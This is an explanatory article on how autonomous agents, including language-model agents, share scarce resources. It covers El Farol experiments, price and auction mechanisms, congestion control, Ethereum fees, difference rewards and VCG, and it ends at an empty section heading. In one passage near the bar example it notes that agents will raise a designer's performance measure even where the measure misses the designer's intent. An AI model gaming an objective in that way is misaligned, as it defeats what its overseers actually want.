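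Challet and Zhang turned the problem into the minority game in 1997. In each round, agents choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reviews the work that followed. Simple agents can keep attendance close to capacity if their strategies are diverse and uncorrelated, but when they reason alike, attendance swings between too high and too low. Human players also produce oscillations and frequent extremes. In *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, Wong, Lim and Gao (2005) found that giving agents in a minority game random initial biases towards their strategies reduced their maladaptive behavior. This is probably because agents with different biases need different amounts of evidence before they switch strategies, so they don't all switch together.

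The effect of similar reasoning is easy to calculate. If each of N agents goes with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of attendance is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

With seven agents, a correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the variance. Variety lowers the correlation, r, but doesn't change the average attendance, Np. The next experiment depends on this distinction.

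### Seven small language models and one resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models play a version of the El Farol game. The models, which had 124 to 410 million parameters, were two copies of GPT-2, a larger GPT-2, and two models each from the Pythia and OPT families. Johnson chose models of this size because they can run on a device such as a car or a medical monitor without an internet connection. Capacity C ranged from 1 to 6 and renewed in full every round, so an overload did not deplete a shared reserve.

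In each round, a model received the recent attendance figures as a string of digits and predicted the next figure. The program running the experiment, which had access to C, turned this prediction into a probability that demand would stay within capacity. Each agent also had a disposition between 0 and 1. At 1 it followed the forecast, so a 70% chance of enough room made it ask for the resource with probability 0.7. At 0 it did the opposite and asked with probability 0.3. At 0.5 it ignored the forecast and asked with probability 0.5. An agent scored a point if it asked and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

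Johnson compared five populations. In the table they run roughly from the lowest overload to the highest when the resource was scarce.

| Population | Models | Disposition adapts | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset | identical | no | no |
| Mixed | different | no | no |
| Mixed learners with groups | different | yes | yes |
| Mixed learners | different | yes | no |
| Identical learners | identical | yes | no |

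Johnson calculated the results for the two identical populations and simulated the other three, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity. When C/N, the ratio of capacity to population, was below about 0.5, the preset population had the least overload. Johnson concluded that diversity and learning make overload worse when resources are scarce. Above 0.5, the mixed learners did best and almost never overloaded the resource. The best-performing population changed at about the same ratio in populations of 11 and 15.

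Groups reduced overload under scarcity and slightly increased it under abundance. In the populations with groups, an agent grew more loyal to its group when the group did well, and left for one with a more similar disposition when its loyalty ran low. The seven agents usually split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent in neither. At C = 2, groups lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points compared with mixed learners without groups. In a population of 15 with a ratio of 0.67, they raised it by 8.9 points. Johnson programmed the grouping, so the experiment doesn't show that such agents would form groups by themselves.

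Johnson's explanation is that groups limit how many agents can move together. A group of k agents that moves as one adds variance in proportion to k², so groups of 3, 3 and 1 give 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, against 49 if all seven move together. This explains the result under abundance, where average demand is below capacity and groups make demand vary more than independent agents do. It is less convincing under scarcity, where average demand is above capacity, because wider swings then bring more rounds in which demand fits. Seven agents that each toss a fair coin exceed a capacity of 2 in 77% of rounds, but if all seven follow a single coin they exceed it in only 50%. The measured benefit of groups under scarcity therefore seems better supported than the explanation for it.

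### What the preset population knew

The preset population won under scarcity because it had information that the others lacked. Its agents were weighted coins, each asking with probability C/N, so that on average exactly C of them asked. This is a per-agent rule, and someone who knows both the capacity and the number of agents has to set it. The other agents were never told either number. With seven agents and a capacity of 2, each asks with probability 2/7, and the chance of overload is

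1 − (5/7)⁷ − 7(2/7)(5/7)⁶ − 21(2/7)²(5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.32

This population differs from the mixed learners in several ways, so a fairer test of variety compares the mixed learners with the identical learners, since both had to learn. Under scarcity, the identical learners had the most overload of any group, so variety helped in that comparison.

The crossover also has a simpler explanation than sophistication. Johnson spaced the starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1, averaging 0.5. If the models all make the same forecast, an average of half the agents request the resource, whatever the forecast is, because the followers and contrarians balance. Expected demand is then 3.5 requests, whether the capacity is 1 or 6. The agents adapted later, but Johnson reports that demand in the population with groups still stayed around 3 to 4 when there was room for more. Seven agents that each decided by flipping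 a fair coin, with no models, learning or groups, would have the same average demand, and it is easy to calculate how often they would overload the resource.

| Capacity C | Preset agents, asking with probability C/7 | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between C = 3 and C = 4, as Johnson's populations do. At C = 1, the mixed learners with groups overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, about as often as the coins did. Most of the difference between scarcity and abundance appears to arise because about half the population requests the resource in either case. The low overload rates under abundance therefore come with idle capacity, since the agents use only three or four of the five or six places.

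Johnson stresses that individual agents can do well while the network fails. At C = 1, agents in the favoured group, which followed their forecasts, won 84.2% of the time. But the scoring rewards predicting the crowd more than getting work done. When demand exceeds capacity, agents win by holding back, so most of these wins went to agents that correctly expected a crowd and went without the resource. An agent that never requested the resource would have won every overloaded round.

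The ratio C/N is still useful because an operator can often estimate it before deployment. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give all the cars the same cheap software. That works only if somebody sets each car's probability of requesting a charge to 2/7 and keeps it up to date. If one station breaks down and the cars keep using 2/7, the chance of overload rises from 32% to 64%. Resetting the probability to 1/7 would lower it to 26%.

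### Do larger models do better?

Mori and Johnson ran companion tests with commercial models in groups of three or four. They told the agents the capacity, the number of players and recent attendance. In groups of four with a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Agents that each ask with probability C/N, which is one half here, would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

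So knowing C and N wasn't enough for these agents to match the coin. The larger models made too many requests. Every overload in this game involves at least three requests, so overloads in 72.5% of rounds mean an average of at least 2.175 requests per round, which is more than the capacity. Mori and Johnson think that models with similar reasoning detect the same patterns in a short history and act together. That may have contributed to the overloads, but it can't be the whole explanation.

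The payoff may encourage agents to overload the resource. With three players and a capacity of one, Mori and Johnson show that the expected number of winners is highest when everyone asks with probability 1/2, which overloads the resource in half of all rounds. Asking with probability 1/3 would lower that to 26%. But everyone asking with probability 1/2 is also an equilibrium, so an agent can play this game well for itself without protecting the resource.

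Instructions made an even larger difference than model size. In groups of three with a capacity of one, all using the larger models, agents told to be optimistic overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds. Agents told to be cautious overloaded it in 25%, about as often as agents that each ask with probability 1/3. But across all the tests, agents that rarely asked had a longest wait for the resource of 73.5 rounds on average, and three of them never got it in 100 rounds.

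The comparison of model sizes is weak evidence. The 43 runs differed in group size, capacity, personality instructions and the method of adding randomness as well as in the model, and Mori and Johnson say these differences may account for part of the gap between the two overload rates. They give no confidence intervals for either rate. The models date from 2025 or earlier, the longest runs had 100 rounds, and the agents could not communicate. In an earlier El Farol experiment by Takata and colleagues, 20 language-model agents that could communicate formed social groups and kept attendance only slightly above capacity.

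Mori and Johnson recommend letting a language model choose the probability of asking while ordinary code makes the random draw, but they did not test this combination. It would make the agents' choices less correlated even if they were all copies of one model. However, the probability would still have to follow C/N, and in an open network that ratio changes whenever someone adds an agent.

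## Can prices share out scarce resources without a central controller?

A designer who tells every agent to ask with probability C/N has to keep both numbers up to date. A price can follow them without anyone counting the agents. In its simplest form it changes after each round by

p(t + 1) = p(t) + k[D(p(t)) − C]

D is the demand at the current price, C is the capacity, and k sets the size of each price change. The price rises when demand exceeds capacity, falls when demand is below capacity, and stays the same only when the two are equal.

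On the fifty-agent server, the charge depended directly on load, at 1 cent for every 200 jobs. If ten more agents join, the load under that formula settles at 1,125 jobs a minute and stays above the capacity of 1,000. Suppose instead that the charge starts at 5 cents and rises every minute by 0.005 cents for each job above capacity. The load then falls from 1,200 to 1,080, 1,032 and 1,013 in successive minutes and settles at 1,000, with a charge of about 6.7 cents. The operator doesn't need to know that ten agents joined, although the adjustment rate k still has to be small enough for the gain and delay.

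When the price of a resource rises, each agent decides for itself what to give up. *Markets and Computation* gives the rule that a program should store a result instead of recomputing it if the storage costs less than the computing it saves. If computing a result costs 2 cents and storing it costs 10 cents an hour, a program should keep results it needs more than five times an hour. If the storage price doubles, it should keep only those it needs more than ten times an hour. Programs drop the least useful results first, and the operator doesn't need to know which ones they are.

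### An auction for processor time

Miller and Drexler wanted prices like these for every part of a computer. *Incentive Engineering*, the companion paper to *Markets and Computation*, presents designs for an auction for processor time and a rental market for storage.

In an auction for processor time, a waiting program isn't running, so it can't raise its bid, and if the price stays above its bid it will wait forever. The proposed solution is to raise the bid automatically at a rate the program chose in advance. In each time slice, the highest bidder runs and pays the second-highest bid. In a single auction of this kind, a bidder does best by bidding what the slice is worth to it, because a lower bid could lose a slice that was worth its price, and a higher bid could make it pay more than the slice is worth.

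If a program's bid restarts from zero after each run and rises by R per slice, then at a steady price P the program runs about once every P/R slices, which gives it a share of R/P of the processor's time. The price settles near the sum of all the programs' rates. Three programs whose bids rise by 1, 2 and 3 cents per slice would produce a price of about 6 cents and get a sixth, a third and a half of the time.

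For storage, every program pays rent equal to the highest bid that the landlord rejected, and a program that can't pay loses its space. Rent also removes programs that nobody uses but that refer to one another in a ring across different companies' machines. Without rent, the companies might have to move these programs onto one machine, which they may not trust, to discover that the ring is useless. With rent, the ring runs out of money because it has no income. A program that several others need but seldom use is harder to handle, because each of them would like the rest to pay the rent. *Incentive Engineering* proposes repaying those who contribute through a surcharge on later use, but leaves the full analysis of this scheme open.

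The design keeps several constraints that no price can change. Programs can't read or alter one another's contents, and a program can contact another only if it created that program or was given access by its own creator or by another program that already had it. Renters pay in advance. If too much demand ignores price, a ceiling on opening bids stops rich newcomers from shutting out a waiting program indefinitely.

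The default bidding strategy also ignores price, since it enters a bid of zero that rises at the fastest available rate. If every program uses this default, the auction becomes turn-taking. The price helps allocate resources only once some programs respond to it by waiting or doing without.

### Spawn: a market in idle workstations

*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a working market of this type, built at Xerox PARC, that auctioned the unused time of office workstations, usually in one-minute slices. The buyers were large simulations that could split into many parts. Each simulation received money at a fixed rate and divided it among its parts, which bid for machines. As a result, a simulation spread to more machines when prices were low and shrank when they rose.

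On one to nine machines, Spawn did about 90% of the work the same machines could have done without it. Most of the loss came from detailed logging and loading every program through a single file server. With six machines and total funding of 6 cents a second, the price should have been 1 cent a second per machine. The measured price averaged 0.98 cents, with a standard deviation of 0.13. When a new task doubled the total funding, the price doubled within a few auction rounds.

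Better-funded tasks also got priority. In one test, a task that arrived with 70% of the funding got about 60% of the machine time, although it waited two and a half minutes for its first slice. Larger simulated networks gave similar results.

| Simulated machines | Shares of funding | Shares of machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 63%, 31%, 6% | 68%, 26%, 6% |
| 64 | 50%, 33%, 17% | 52%, 31%, 17% |

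Prices evened out less well across space. When each machine was connected to only four others, rich and poor tasks clustered in different places, and prices differed between those places. The difference disappeared when tasks funded only their parts on the cheapest machines, but balancing the auctions' revenues still took longer in larger networks.

The auction price was also unsteady. With three bidders whose funds grew by $1, $2 and $3 per auction, it averaged the expected $6, the sum of those rates, but kept swinging between $3 and $8. Waldspurger and colleagues therefore suggested dropping the auction and dividing the machine's time in proportion to funding, which gives the same average shares at a steady price.

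Spawn shows that a market can assign machines without a central scheduler. It is weaker evidence that a market outperforms one, because the benchmark was the same work run independently on the same machines. People also had to decide how much money each user deserved, and the system had no protection against forged currency.

### A market for holding up an unstable structure

A few years later, the PARC group used a market to control a physical system. In simulations, Guenther, Hogg and Huberman (1997), in *Power Markets for Controlling Smart Matter*, tried to hold 27 masses in a line. Springs joined neighbouring masses, and an outside force pushed each one further away once it had moved, as gravity does with a pencil standing on its tip. Each mass had an agent that could push it back but had to buy the power to do so. Agent i demanded

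P_i = b|x_i|w_i / p

where x_i is its mass's displacement, w_i its wealth, p the price of power, and b a constant. The suppliers offered more power at higher prices, up to a limit, and the market set the price at which supply equalled demand. All the money spent went back to the agents in equal shares.

The researchers compared the market with two local controls, in which each agent pushed in proportion to its own displacement. In one, every agent had its own small power limit. In the other, the agents shared a pool of power and all cut back by the same factor when their total demand exceeded it. With the same total power available, the market brought the masses back towards the line and both local controls failed. With a little more power, the pooled control could also hold the chain, but unlike the market, it failed after the researchers switched off the middle actuator.

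Guenther and colleagues' equations suggest that the market held the chain because it pushed harder against small displacements, although their own explanation is that it directs power to where it is most needed. With their settings, no agent could lose more than about 2% of its wealth in the first run, so the market divided power almost exactly in proportion to displacement, as the pooled control did. The two differed in how much power they used in total. Below the limit, the pooled control used 0.2 times the sum of all displacements, while the market used about 0.26 times the square root of that sum. When the displacements add up to 0.25, the pooled control uses 0.05 units of power and the market uses 0.13. A local control that pushed as hard against small displacements might have held the chain too.

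*Controlling Smart Matter* (Hogg and Huberman, 1996) compared ways to organise control without a market. It tested local control, a global controller with access to every displacement, and hierarchies that pass averages up and down. The global controller needed the least force, local control the most, and hierarchies came in between. The global controller pushed only against the two patterns of movement that would otherwise grow, while local agents also pushed against movements that would have died out anyway. By the paper's formulas, local control must be twice as strong overall as global control with 8 agents, and 5.7 times as strong with 64.

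Global control loses some of this advantage when sensors and actuators are imperfect. Every agent's push then depends on every other agent's faulty reading, and the destabilising effect can grow in proportion to the number of agents, much faster than under purely local control. Hogg and Huberman therefore consider a hierarchy a reasonable compromise. A market might be another, since each agent needs only one number from the rest of the system, but neither paper compares a market with a global controller or a hierarchy.

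Ygge and Akkermans, in *Decentralized Markets Versus Central Control*, did compare several markets with standard engineering controls, for the climate in large buildings. They concluded that "local information plus market communication produces global control". On this view, a market is another way to give local decision-makers the information that a central controller would have used. (The same approach reached hardware control in Berlin, Hogg and Jackson (1998), in *Market-based control of active surfaces*, where an array of air jets lifts and moves a flat object.)

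### How the internet recovered from congestion collapse

The internet is the largest network that shares capacity without a central controller, and its hosts don't pay for each packet. Jacobson reports in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* that in October 1986, data between two sites in Berkeley 400 yards apart slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. When queues grew long, computers mistook delayed packets for lost ones and sent them again. The copies made the queues longer, so the network was busy carrying data that had already arrived.

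Jacobson's remedy changed the software that sends the data. A host raises its sending rate gradually while packets get through and cuts it sharply when one is lost. The standard version, called additive increase and multiplicative decrease, adds one packet per round trip to the number in transit and halves that number when it detects a loss. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* describes the solution as still in use.

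Halving also makes the shares more equal. Suppose two hosts share a link that can carry 100 packets per round trip, and one sends 20 while the other sends 80. The link overflows and both halve, to 10 and 40. They then add one packet each per round trip until they reach 35 and 65, and halve again. After the next series of increases, they are at 42.5 and 57.5. Each halving also halves the gap between them, and the equal increases don't widen it again, so the hosts approach an even split although neither has information about the other.

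But this works only if both hosts halve. If the larger one ignores losses, the other falls from 20 packets to 15, then 11, then 8, and the larger one takes the rest. A lost packet therefore works as a signal but not as a charge, because a host that ignores it gains capacity. Hosts follow the rule mostly because a few suppliers write the networking software and most users never change it. Congestion control is an example of order without a controller, but that order depends on a common instruction built into every host.

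Changing the instruction can also change who gets the capacity. The 1994 design TCP Vegas slows down when delay increases, before any packet is lost. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* credits it with starting a line of research that includes Google's BBR. Slowing down early helps keep queues short, but a host that does so may lose capacity to hosts that wait for packet loss.

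### Why simple rules can solve a network-wide problem

In the late 1990s the mathematician Frank Kelly, with Aman Maulloo and David Tan, showed what rules of this type can achieve. In their model, sender r transmits at rate x_r and is willing to pay w_r per second. Each link on its route has a price per unit of data that rises with the link's load, and q_r is the sum of those prices. The sender adjusts its rate according to

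dx_r/dt = κ(w_r − x_r q_r)

The constant κ sets how fast the rate adjusts. The first term in the brackets raises the rate by a fixed amount, and the second lowers it in proportion to the current rate, so the equation is a smooth form of additive increase and multiplicative decrease. The rate settles at x_r = w_r/q_r, where the sender spends exactly what it is willing to pay.

To prove that the whole network comes to rest, Kelly and colleagues used the quantity

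V = Σ_r w_r log x_r − Σ_l K_l

where K_l is the cost of congestion on link l, found by adding up its price from zero load to its current load. If sender r raises its rate slightly, V changes at the rate w_r/x_r − q_r. Multiplying this by the sender's own adjustment and adding up over all senders gives

dV/dt = κ Σ_r (w_r − x_r q_r)² / x_r

A sum of squares can't be negative, so V never falls. V also has only one peak, so the network climbs to it from any starting point where every sender is active. No computer calculates V or knows every route. The proof assumes that prices reach senders immediately. If prices arrive late, the adjustment has to be slow enough to allow for the delay, as in the two-resource model.

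If all senders are willing to pay the same amount, the peak is close to the proportionally fair division, provided prices stay low until a link is nearly full. For example, two links in a row might each have a capacity of 12 megabits a second. One sender uses both links, and two others use one link each.

| Division | Long route | Each short route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 12 | 24 |
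| Proportionally fair | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Equal | 6 | 6 | 18 |

The sender on the long route pays for two links for every megabit, so the same payment buys half as much. It still gets some capacity, whereas a controller that maximized only total traffic would cut it off.

Kelly had also shown that if users pay real money, the system can rely on their self-interest instead of their obedience. If each user chooses w_r to maximise its benefit minus its payment, and is too small to affect prices, the outcome maximises the users' total benefit. Waldspurger and colleagues also proposed dividing a resource in proportion to what each user pays, after their auctions proved unsteady.

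### An automatic price: Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum, a blockchain that records transactions in a new block about every 12 seconds, charges such a price automatically. Every transaction must pay a base fee for each unit of computation, and the system destroys the money. If b is the fee, g the amount of computation in the last block, and T the target, the next fee is

b_next = b[1 + (g − T) / 8T]

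A block can hold at most 2T, twice the target T, so a full block raises the base fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. Ten full blocks in a row multiply the fee by 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.25, in two minutes. Users can't ignore the base fee the way an internet host can ignore a lost packet, because any block containing a transaction that offers less is invalid. The 2T limit is also a fixed rule, and it caps the load while the fee adjusts.

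Whether the fee settles depends on how sharply demand reacts to it. Suppose that near the equilibrium a 1% rise in the fee cuts demand by e%. Each block then multiplies a small error in the fee by 1 − e/8. The error shrinks if e is below 16 and grows if e is above 16. If e is above 8, the fee also alternates between too high and too low from one block to the next.

A value as high as 16 can occur when users have nearly the same limit on what they will pay. Suppose a new group of users arrives for each block, with just enough transactions to fill it, and their limits are spread evenly between 95 and 105. The right fee is 100, and e is 20. If the fee starts at 101, it moves to 98.5, 102.2, 96.5 and then 104.9. After that, every second block is full, the others are empty or nearly empty, and the fee never settles into a stable cycle. People are unlikely to have such similar limits, but agents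 that run on the same model and do the same work could come closer.

Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, proved that the fee converges if the step is small enough, and that larger steps can produce instability and chaos in a wide range of conditions. Their later paper, *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets*, found that even when the fee is chaotic, the long-run average load is between the target and about 6% above it.

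A full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 1.125 × 0.875 = 0.984, which leaves it slightly lower. For the fee to stay within bounds over a long period, blocks must therefore be slightly above the target on average. In the worst case, all blocks are either full or empty and 53% are full, so the average load is 6% above the target. In the example with limits between 95 and 105, it is 5.6% above. Ethereum's recorded average was 2% to 3% above.

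The fee is designed to control the average load, which would stay very close to its target even if the fee swung by 12% from block to block. A user who needs a transaction in a particular block would notice those swings.

### What if the agents only follow their own interest?

Internet hosts follow a common rule and Ethereum's users face an unavoidable charge, but another possibility is to give selfish agents the proportionally fair payoffs for which Courcoubetis and Dimakis proved convergence. Their model has no money. Agents queue for resources, and waiting time acts as a price by making crowded resources less attractive. The proof shows that a measure of the distance between the current mix of strategies and an equilibrium mix never increases.

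The assumptions are demanding. The population must be so large that no single agent has a noticeable effect, and agents must switch strategies continuously. Courcoubetis and Dimakis chose continuous time to avoid the instability that large steps can cause, the same problem that Ethereum's fee has. The starting mix must also contain every strategy that some equilibrium requires, because unused strategies stay unused, as in Youssefmir and Huberman's model.

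The result that selfish agents do as well as centrally coordinated ones also requires that actions take no time apart from the waiting. When actions do take time, the agents still converge to an equilibrium, but it may not be the one a coordinator would choose.

The proof of convergence also assumes that waiting times adjust immediately to the agents' choices. If queues change only as fast as the agents do, Courcoubetis and Dimakis prove only that a system which starts near equilibrium stays near it. They illustrate this case with New York taxi data from Friday mornings in March 2013, divided into 64 regions. The simulated drivers learned which strategies paid best and abandoned the poor ones. But waiting times in the regions kept oscillating for a long time, because many combinations of them were compatible with equilibrium.

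## How can rewards be written so that each agent's gain is the network's gain?

The taxi drivers in Courcoubetis and Dimakis's simulation learned which strategies paid them best. This learning helps a network only if each agent's payoff reflects how its actions affect everyone else.

Suppose each agent using a server gets a benefit of 10 − n when n agents use it, because every extra agent slows down the rest. Agents keep joining as long as they get some benefit, so nine join and get 1 each, for a total of 9. The total, n(10 − n), is highest with five agents, who get 5 each, or 25 in all. A sixth agent would get 4 but take 1 from each of the other five, so the total would fall to 24.

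One remedy is to reward every agent with the total for the whole server. The sixth agent would then lower its own reward from 25 to 24 by joining, so it would stay out. This works on one small server. But suppose a network has 100 such servers and rewards every agent with their combined total. If each server's total varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 3, the sum for the other 99 has a standard deviation of about 30, and the agent has to detect the difference of 1 that joining makes. It would need about 900 rounds of joining and 900 of staying out to bring the noise in each average down to the size of that difference.

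Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *A Survey of Collective Intelligence*, concluded that rewarding each agent for the network's total performance does not scale, because the effects of all the other agents make its own effect hard to detect. Tumer and Wolpert's later *A Survey of Collectives* compares such rewards to stock options, which usually work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see the effect of their own work on the share price.

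### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

Wolpert and Tumer's answer was the difference reward, which pays an agent the network's performance with its action minus the performance without it:

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z is the list of all the agents' actions and G measures the performance of the whole network. On the server, an agent that brings the number of users to n receives

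n(10 − n) − (n − 1)(11 − n) = 11 − 2n

The fifth user's reward is 1 and the sixth's is −1, so agents stop joining a server once it has five users. The other 99 servers' totals are the same with and without the joining agent, so they cancel in the subtraction.

The difference reward balances two properties, alignment and sensitivity. A reward is aligned ("factored" in Wolpert and Tumer's terms) if any change in one agent's action raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises G. The difference reward is aligned because the agent can't influence the subtracted term, so its reward and G always change by the same amount. Sensitivity, or "learnability", is how much a reward depends on the agent's own action relative to everyone else's actions. The total is aligned but insensitive, while the plain benefit, 10 − n, depends on only one server but isn't aligned.

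In general, as Tumer and Wolpert note, a reward can't be both aligned for every agent and independent of what the others do. With the server, for example, whether an agent should join depends on how many others are there. But a designer can reduce this dependence, because the subtracted term can be anything the agent's own action doesn't affect. Under mild approximations, the most sensitive choice is the average performance over all the actions the agent might have taken.

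If a server has four other users and an agent joins it half the time, the total is 25 when the agent joins and 24 when it doesn't, so the average is 24.5. Measured against this average, joining earns 0.5 and staying out earns −0.5, instead of the 1 and 0 they earn when the reward is calculated by removing the agent. The gap is the same, but one more user changes each reward by 1, instead of changing the reward for joining by 2. This halves the variance when the agent compares rounds it joined with rounds it didn't. Tumer and Wolpert report that a simple approximation to this average almost always produced better results than removing the agent.

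Aligned rewards don't guarantee the best outcome. If two agents earn 1 each by working alone and 10 in total on a joint job, neither gains by switching to the joint job first, so they can stay at a total of 2. Redundant agents cause another problem. If either of two checkers would catch an error, removing one changes nothing, so both get a difference reward of zero. If both then leave at once, nobody catches the error.

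The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could arrive. It pays each checker half, and its payments always add up to the total. But on the server it gives n identical users 10 − n each, which again attracts nine of them.

### 168 agents and seven nights

In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) tested the difference reward on a version of the El Farol problem. Every week, each of 168 agents picked one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group, which peaks at six visitors. Agents couldn't stay home, so total attendance was four times what the bar could comfortably hold over the week.

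Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for each night and updated the estimate for the night it had just attended. It chose nights at random, favouring those with high estimates, and its choices became less random over time. The researchers compared three rewards, first with only one night counting towards the total and then with all seven counting equally.

| Reward | Weeks to reach the best result, one night counts | Weeks, all nights count | Typical weekly total at week 2,000, all nights count |
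|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | about 250 | fewer than 220 | 13.05 |
| Network total | 1,250 | 6,500 | 6.01 |
| Equal share of the night's value | never | never | 3.25 |

With an equal share, each visitor gets e^(−x/6), which is higher on emptier nights. The agents therefore spread out until every night has about 24 visitors and is badly overcrowded. Performance got worse over time even though the shares add up exactly to the total.

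Under the difference reward, six nights had six visitors each and the remaining 132 agents all went on the seventh night, an arrangement that few designers would have written down. This is the best possible result, because the surplus agents have to go on some night and do the least harm if they all go on the same one. An agent in the crowd has no reason to switch nights, since its leaving would make almost no difference to a night with 132 visitors, while adding a seventh visitor to one of the other nights would lower that night's value by about 0.03.

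The difference reward was also easier to compute, because an agent needed only the attendance on its own night, whereas the network total required attendance for all seven. When Wolpert and colleagues increased the number of agents, performance fell under the network total but hardly changed under the difference reward. Tumer and Wolpert report that, in other work, the method moved data through a network faster than the best possible shortest-path routing, even though the shortest-path system had information that the agents lacked.

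No rule told the agents which night to attend, but all 168 ran the same learning program and followed the same per-agent rule for how quickly to reduce random choices. If the bar's capacity changed after they had nearly stopped experimenting, they would probably be slow to notice. The designer also has to write down G, and agents will raise G even where it fails to measure what the designer wants, a problem covered in the section on gaming.

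### Rewards for teams of language models

In the bar example, working out what would have happened without an agent takes one subtraction. When language-model agents build on one another's messages, it usually requires rerunning the work without that agent. Research on this is at an early stage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how to assign credit when training language models, includes 69 papers, six of which deal with several agents.

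Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models on mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, wrote out its reasoning, and the other, the Solver, read it and gave the answer. Under a shared reward, the Thinker gets full credit even when the Solver would have found the answer anyway, which encourages free-riding. Li and colleagues therefore had the Solver also answer alone, and rewarded the Thinker by the difference between the team's result and the Solver's solo result. They couldn't measure the Solver's contribution the same way, because there is no answer without the Solver, so they based its reward on a mixture of the team's result and its solo result.

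In the main comparison, across four models and up to five sets of problems, the difference reward beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 cases. On the largest set, of 500 problems, it did better for all four models, but by only 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, which is within the sampling error of a single test of that size. With a different training algorithm, one model's score on that set fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. The difference reward also used more computation. The experiment therefore gives some support to rewarding agents for their contributions, but the gains are much smaller and less reliable than at the bar. With only two agents, there was little noise from others for the reward to remove.

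In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object to removing an agent at all. Removal leaves a gap in the text that later agents read, and they might never see such a gap in normal work. The gap shifts the credit for every message the agent might have written at that point by the same amount. This doesn't change which message looks best, but it distorts comparisons between agents, and repeating the test doesn't remove the distortion. Chen and colleagues instead go back to the moment before a message, replace it with another that the same agent might have written, and let the team finish.

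With four repetitions for each alternative message, this method ranked the alternatives much as a more thorough test with 16 repetitions did, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation between two 16-repetition tests was 0.73. A model trained to predict the value of each message, the usual shortcut, reached only 0.29. In training a team of two, the method beat the stronger of two rival methods by 8.28 percentage points on the set of 500 problems.

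The price is computation. If σ² is the variance of the result for a given message, and the method tries m alternatives c times each, the random error in each message's credit has a variance of

σ²m / (c(m − 1))

If a team succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25, and four alternatives with four repetitions each give an error of about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take more than 500 runs for one message. The formula doesn't contain the number of agents, but each additional message needs its own runs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) also identifies the method's limitation as computation that grows with the number of messages.

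Replaying also requires a complete record of everything that affected the outcome. Chen and colleagues say that they can guarantee nothing if an agent has unrecorded memory or acts on an outside world that nobody can reset. Both are likely in an open network, where owners keep their code private. Difference rewards of this kind therefore suit a single developer who trains a team better than an operator who has to manage strangers' agents. (Another approach for chains of agents is to have each one pay the agent whose work it uses, which the next section takes up.)

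### Taxes and honest reports

The developer of a team can decide what its agents are rewarded for. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) observe in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* that the designer then controls the agents' entire "psychology", so no auction is needed to make them honest. The 132 agents at the bar on the crowded night had no owners who could object to that outcome. Agents that work for different owners already have their own goals, and the operator can only add payments on top of those goals.

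On the server, a toll of n − 1 per user aligns each agent's gain with the network's. Each user keeps its benefit of 10 − n and pays 1 for the harm it causes each of the other n − 1 users, which leaves 11 − 2n. This equals the difference reward, so five agents join again. Economists call such a toll a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing externalities in 1920.

To set the toll, the operator has to know how much harm an extra user does. If a slowdown costs some users 3 and others nothing, the operator must ask them, and those who want the server to themselves will exaggerate. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, removes the reason to exaggerate. All agents report what each possible outcome is worth to them, and the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total. Agent i then pays

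(the best total the others could have had without i) − (the total the others get with i present)

Suppose three agents each want one of two places on a server, and a place is worth 9 to the first, 6 to the second and 4 to the third. The first two get the places. The other agents would get 6 + 4 = 10 without the first agent but get only 6 with it, so it pays the difference, 4. The second also pays 4, and the third pays nothing.

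Lying doesn't help any of the agents, as in a single round of Miller and Drexler's auction for processor time. If the agent with a value of 6 reports 3 to save money, it loses a place that would have left it 2 better off. After paying, the first agent is left with 5, which is the total of 15 with it present minus the 10 the others could have had without it. VCG therefore gives each agent a difference reward, calculated from reports. Tumer and Wolpert point out the connection with the Groves mechanism, the family that includes VCG.

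VCG still needs a rule limiting each owner to one account, and its payments don't enforce that rule. Suppose one agent needs both places and values the pair at 10, while a second values the pair at 9. The first should win. But if the second agent opens two accounts and each bids 8 for a single place, the accounts win both places and pay 2 each. Their owner gets something worth 9 for 4, and the network loses 1 because the places went to the agent that values them less.

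The mechanism also has to find the best allocation, then repeat the calculation for each paying agent with that agent left out. For difficult scheduling problems, the operator may have to accept an approximate answer, which can make lying profitable again.

### Why the money doesn't add up

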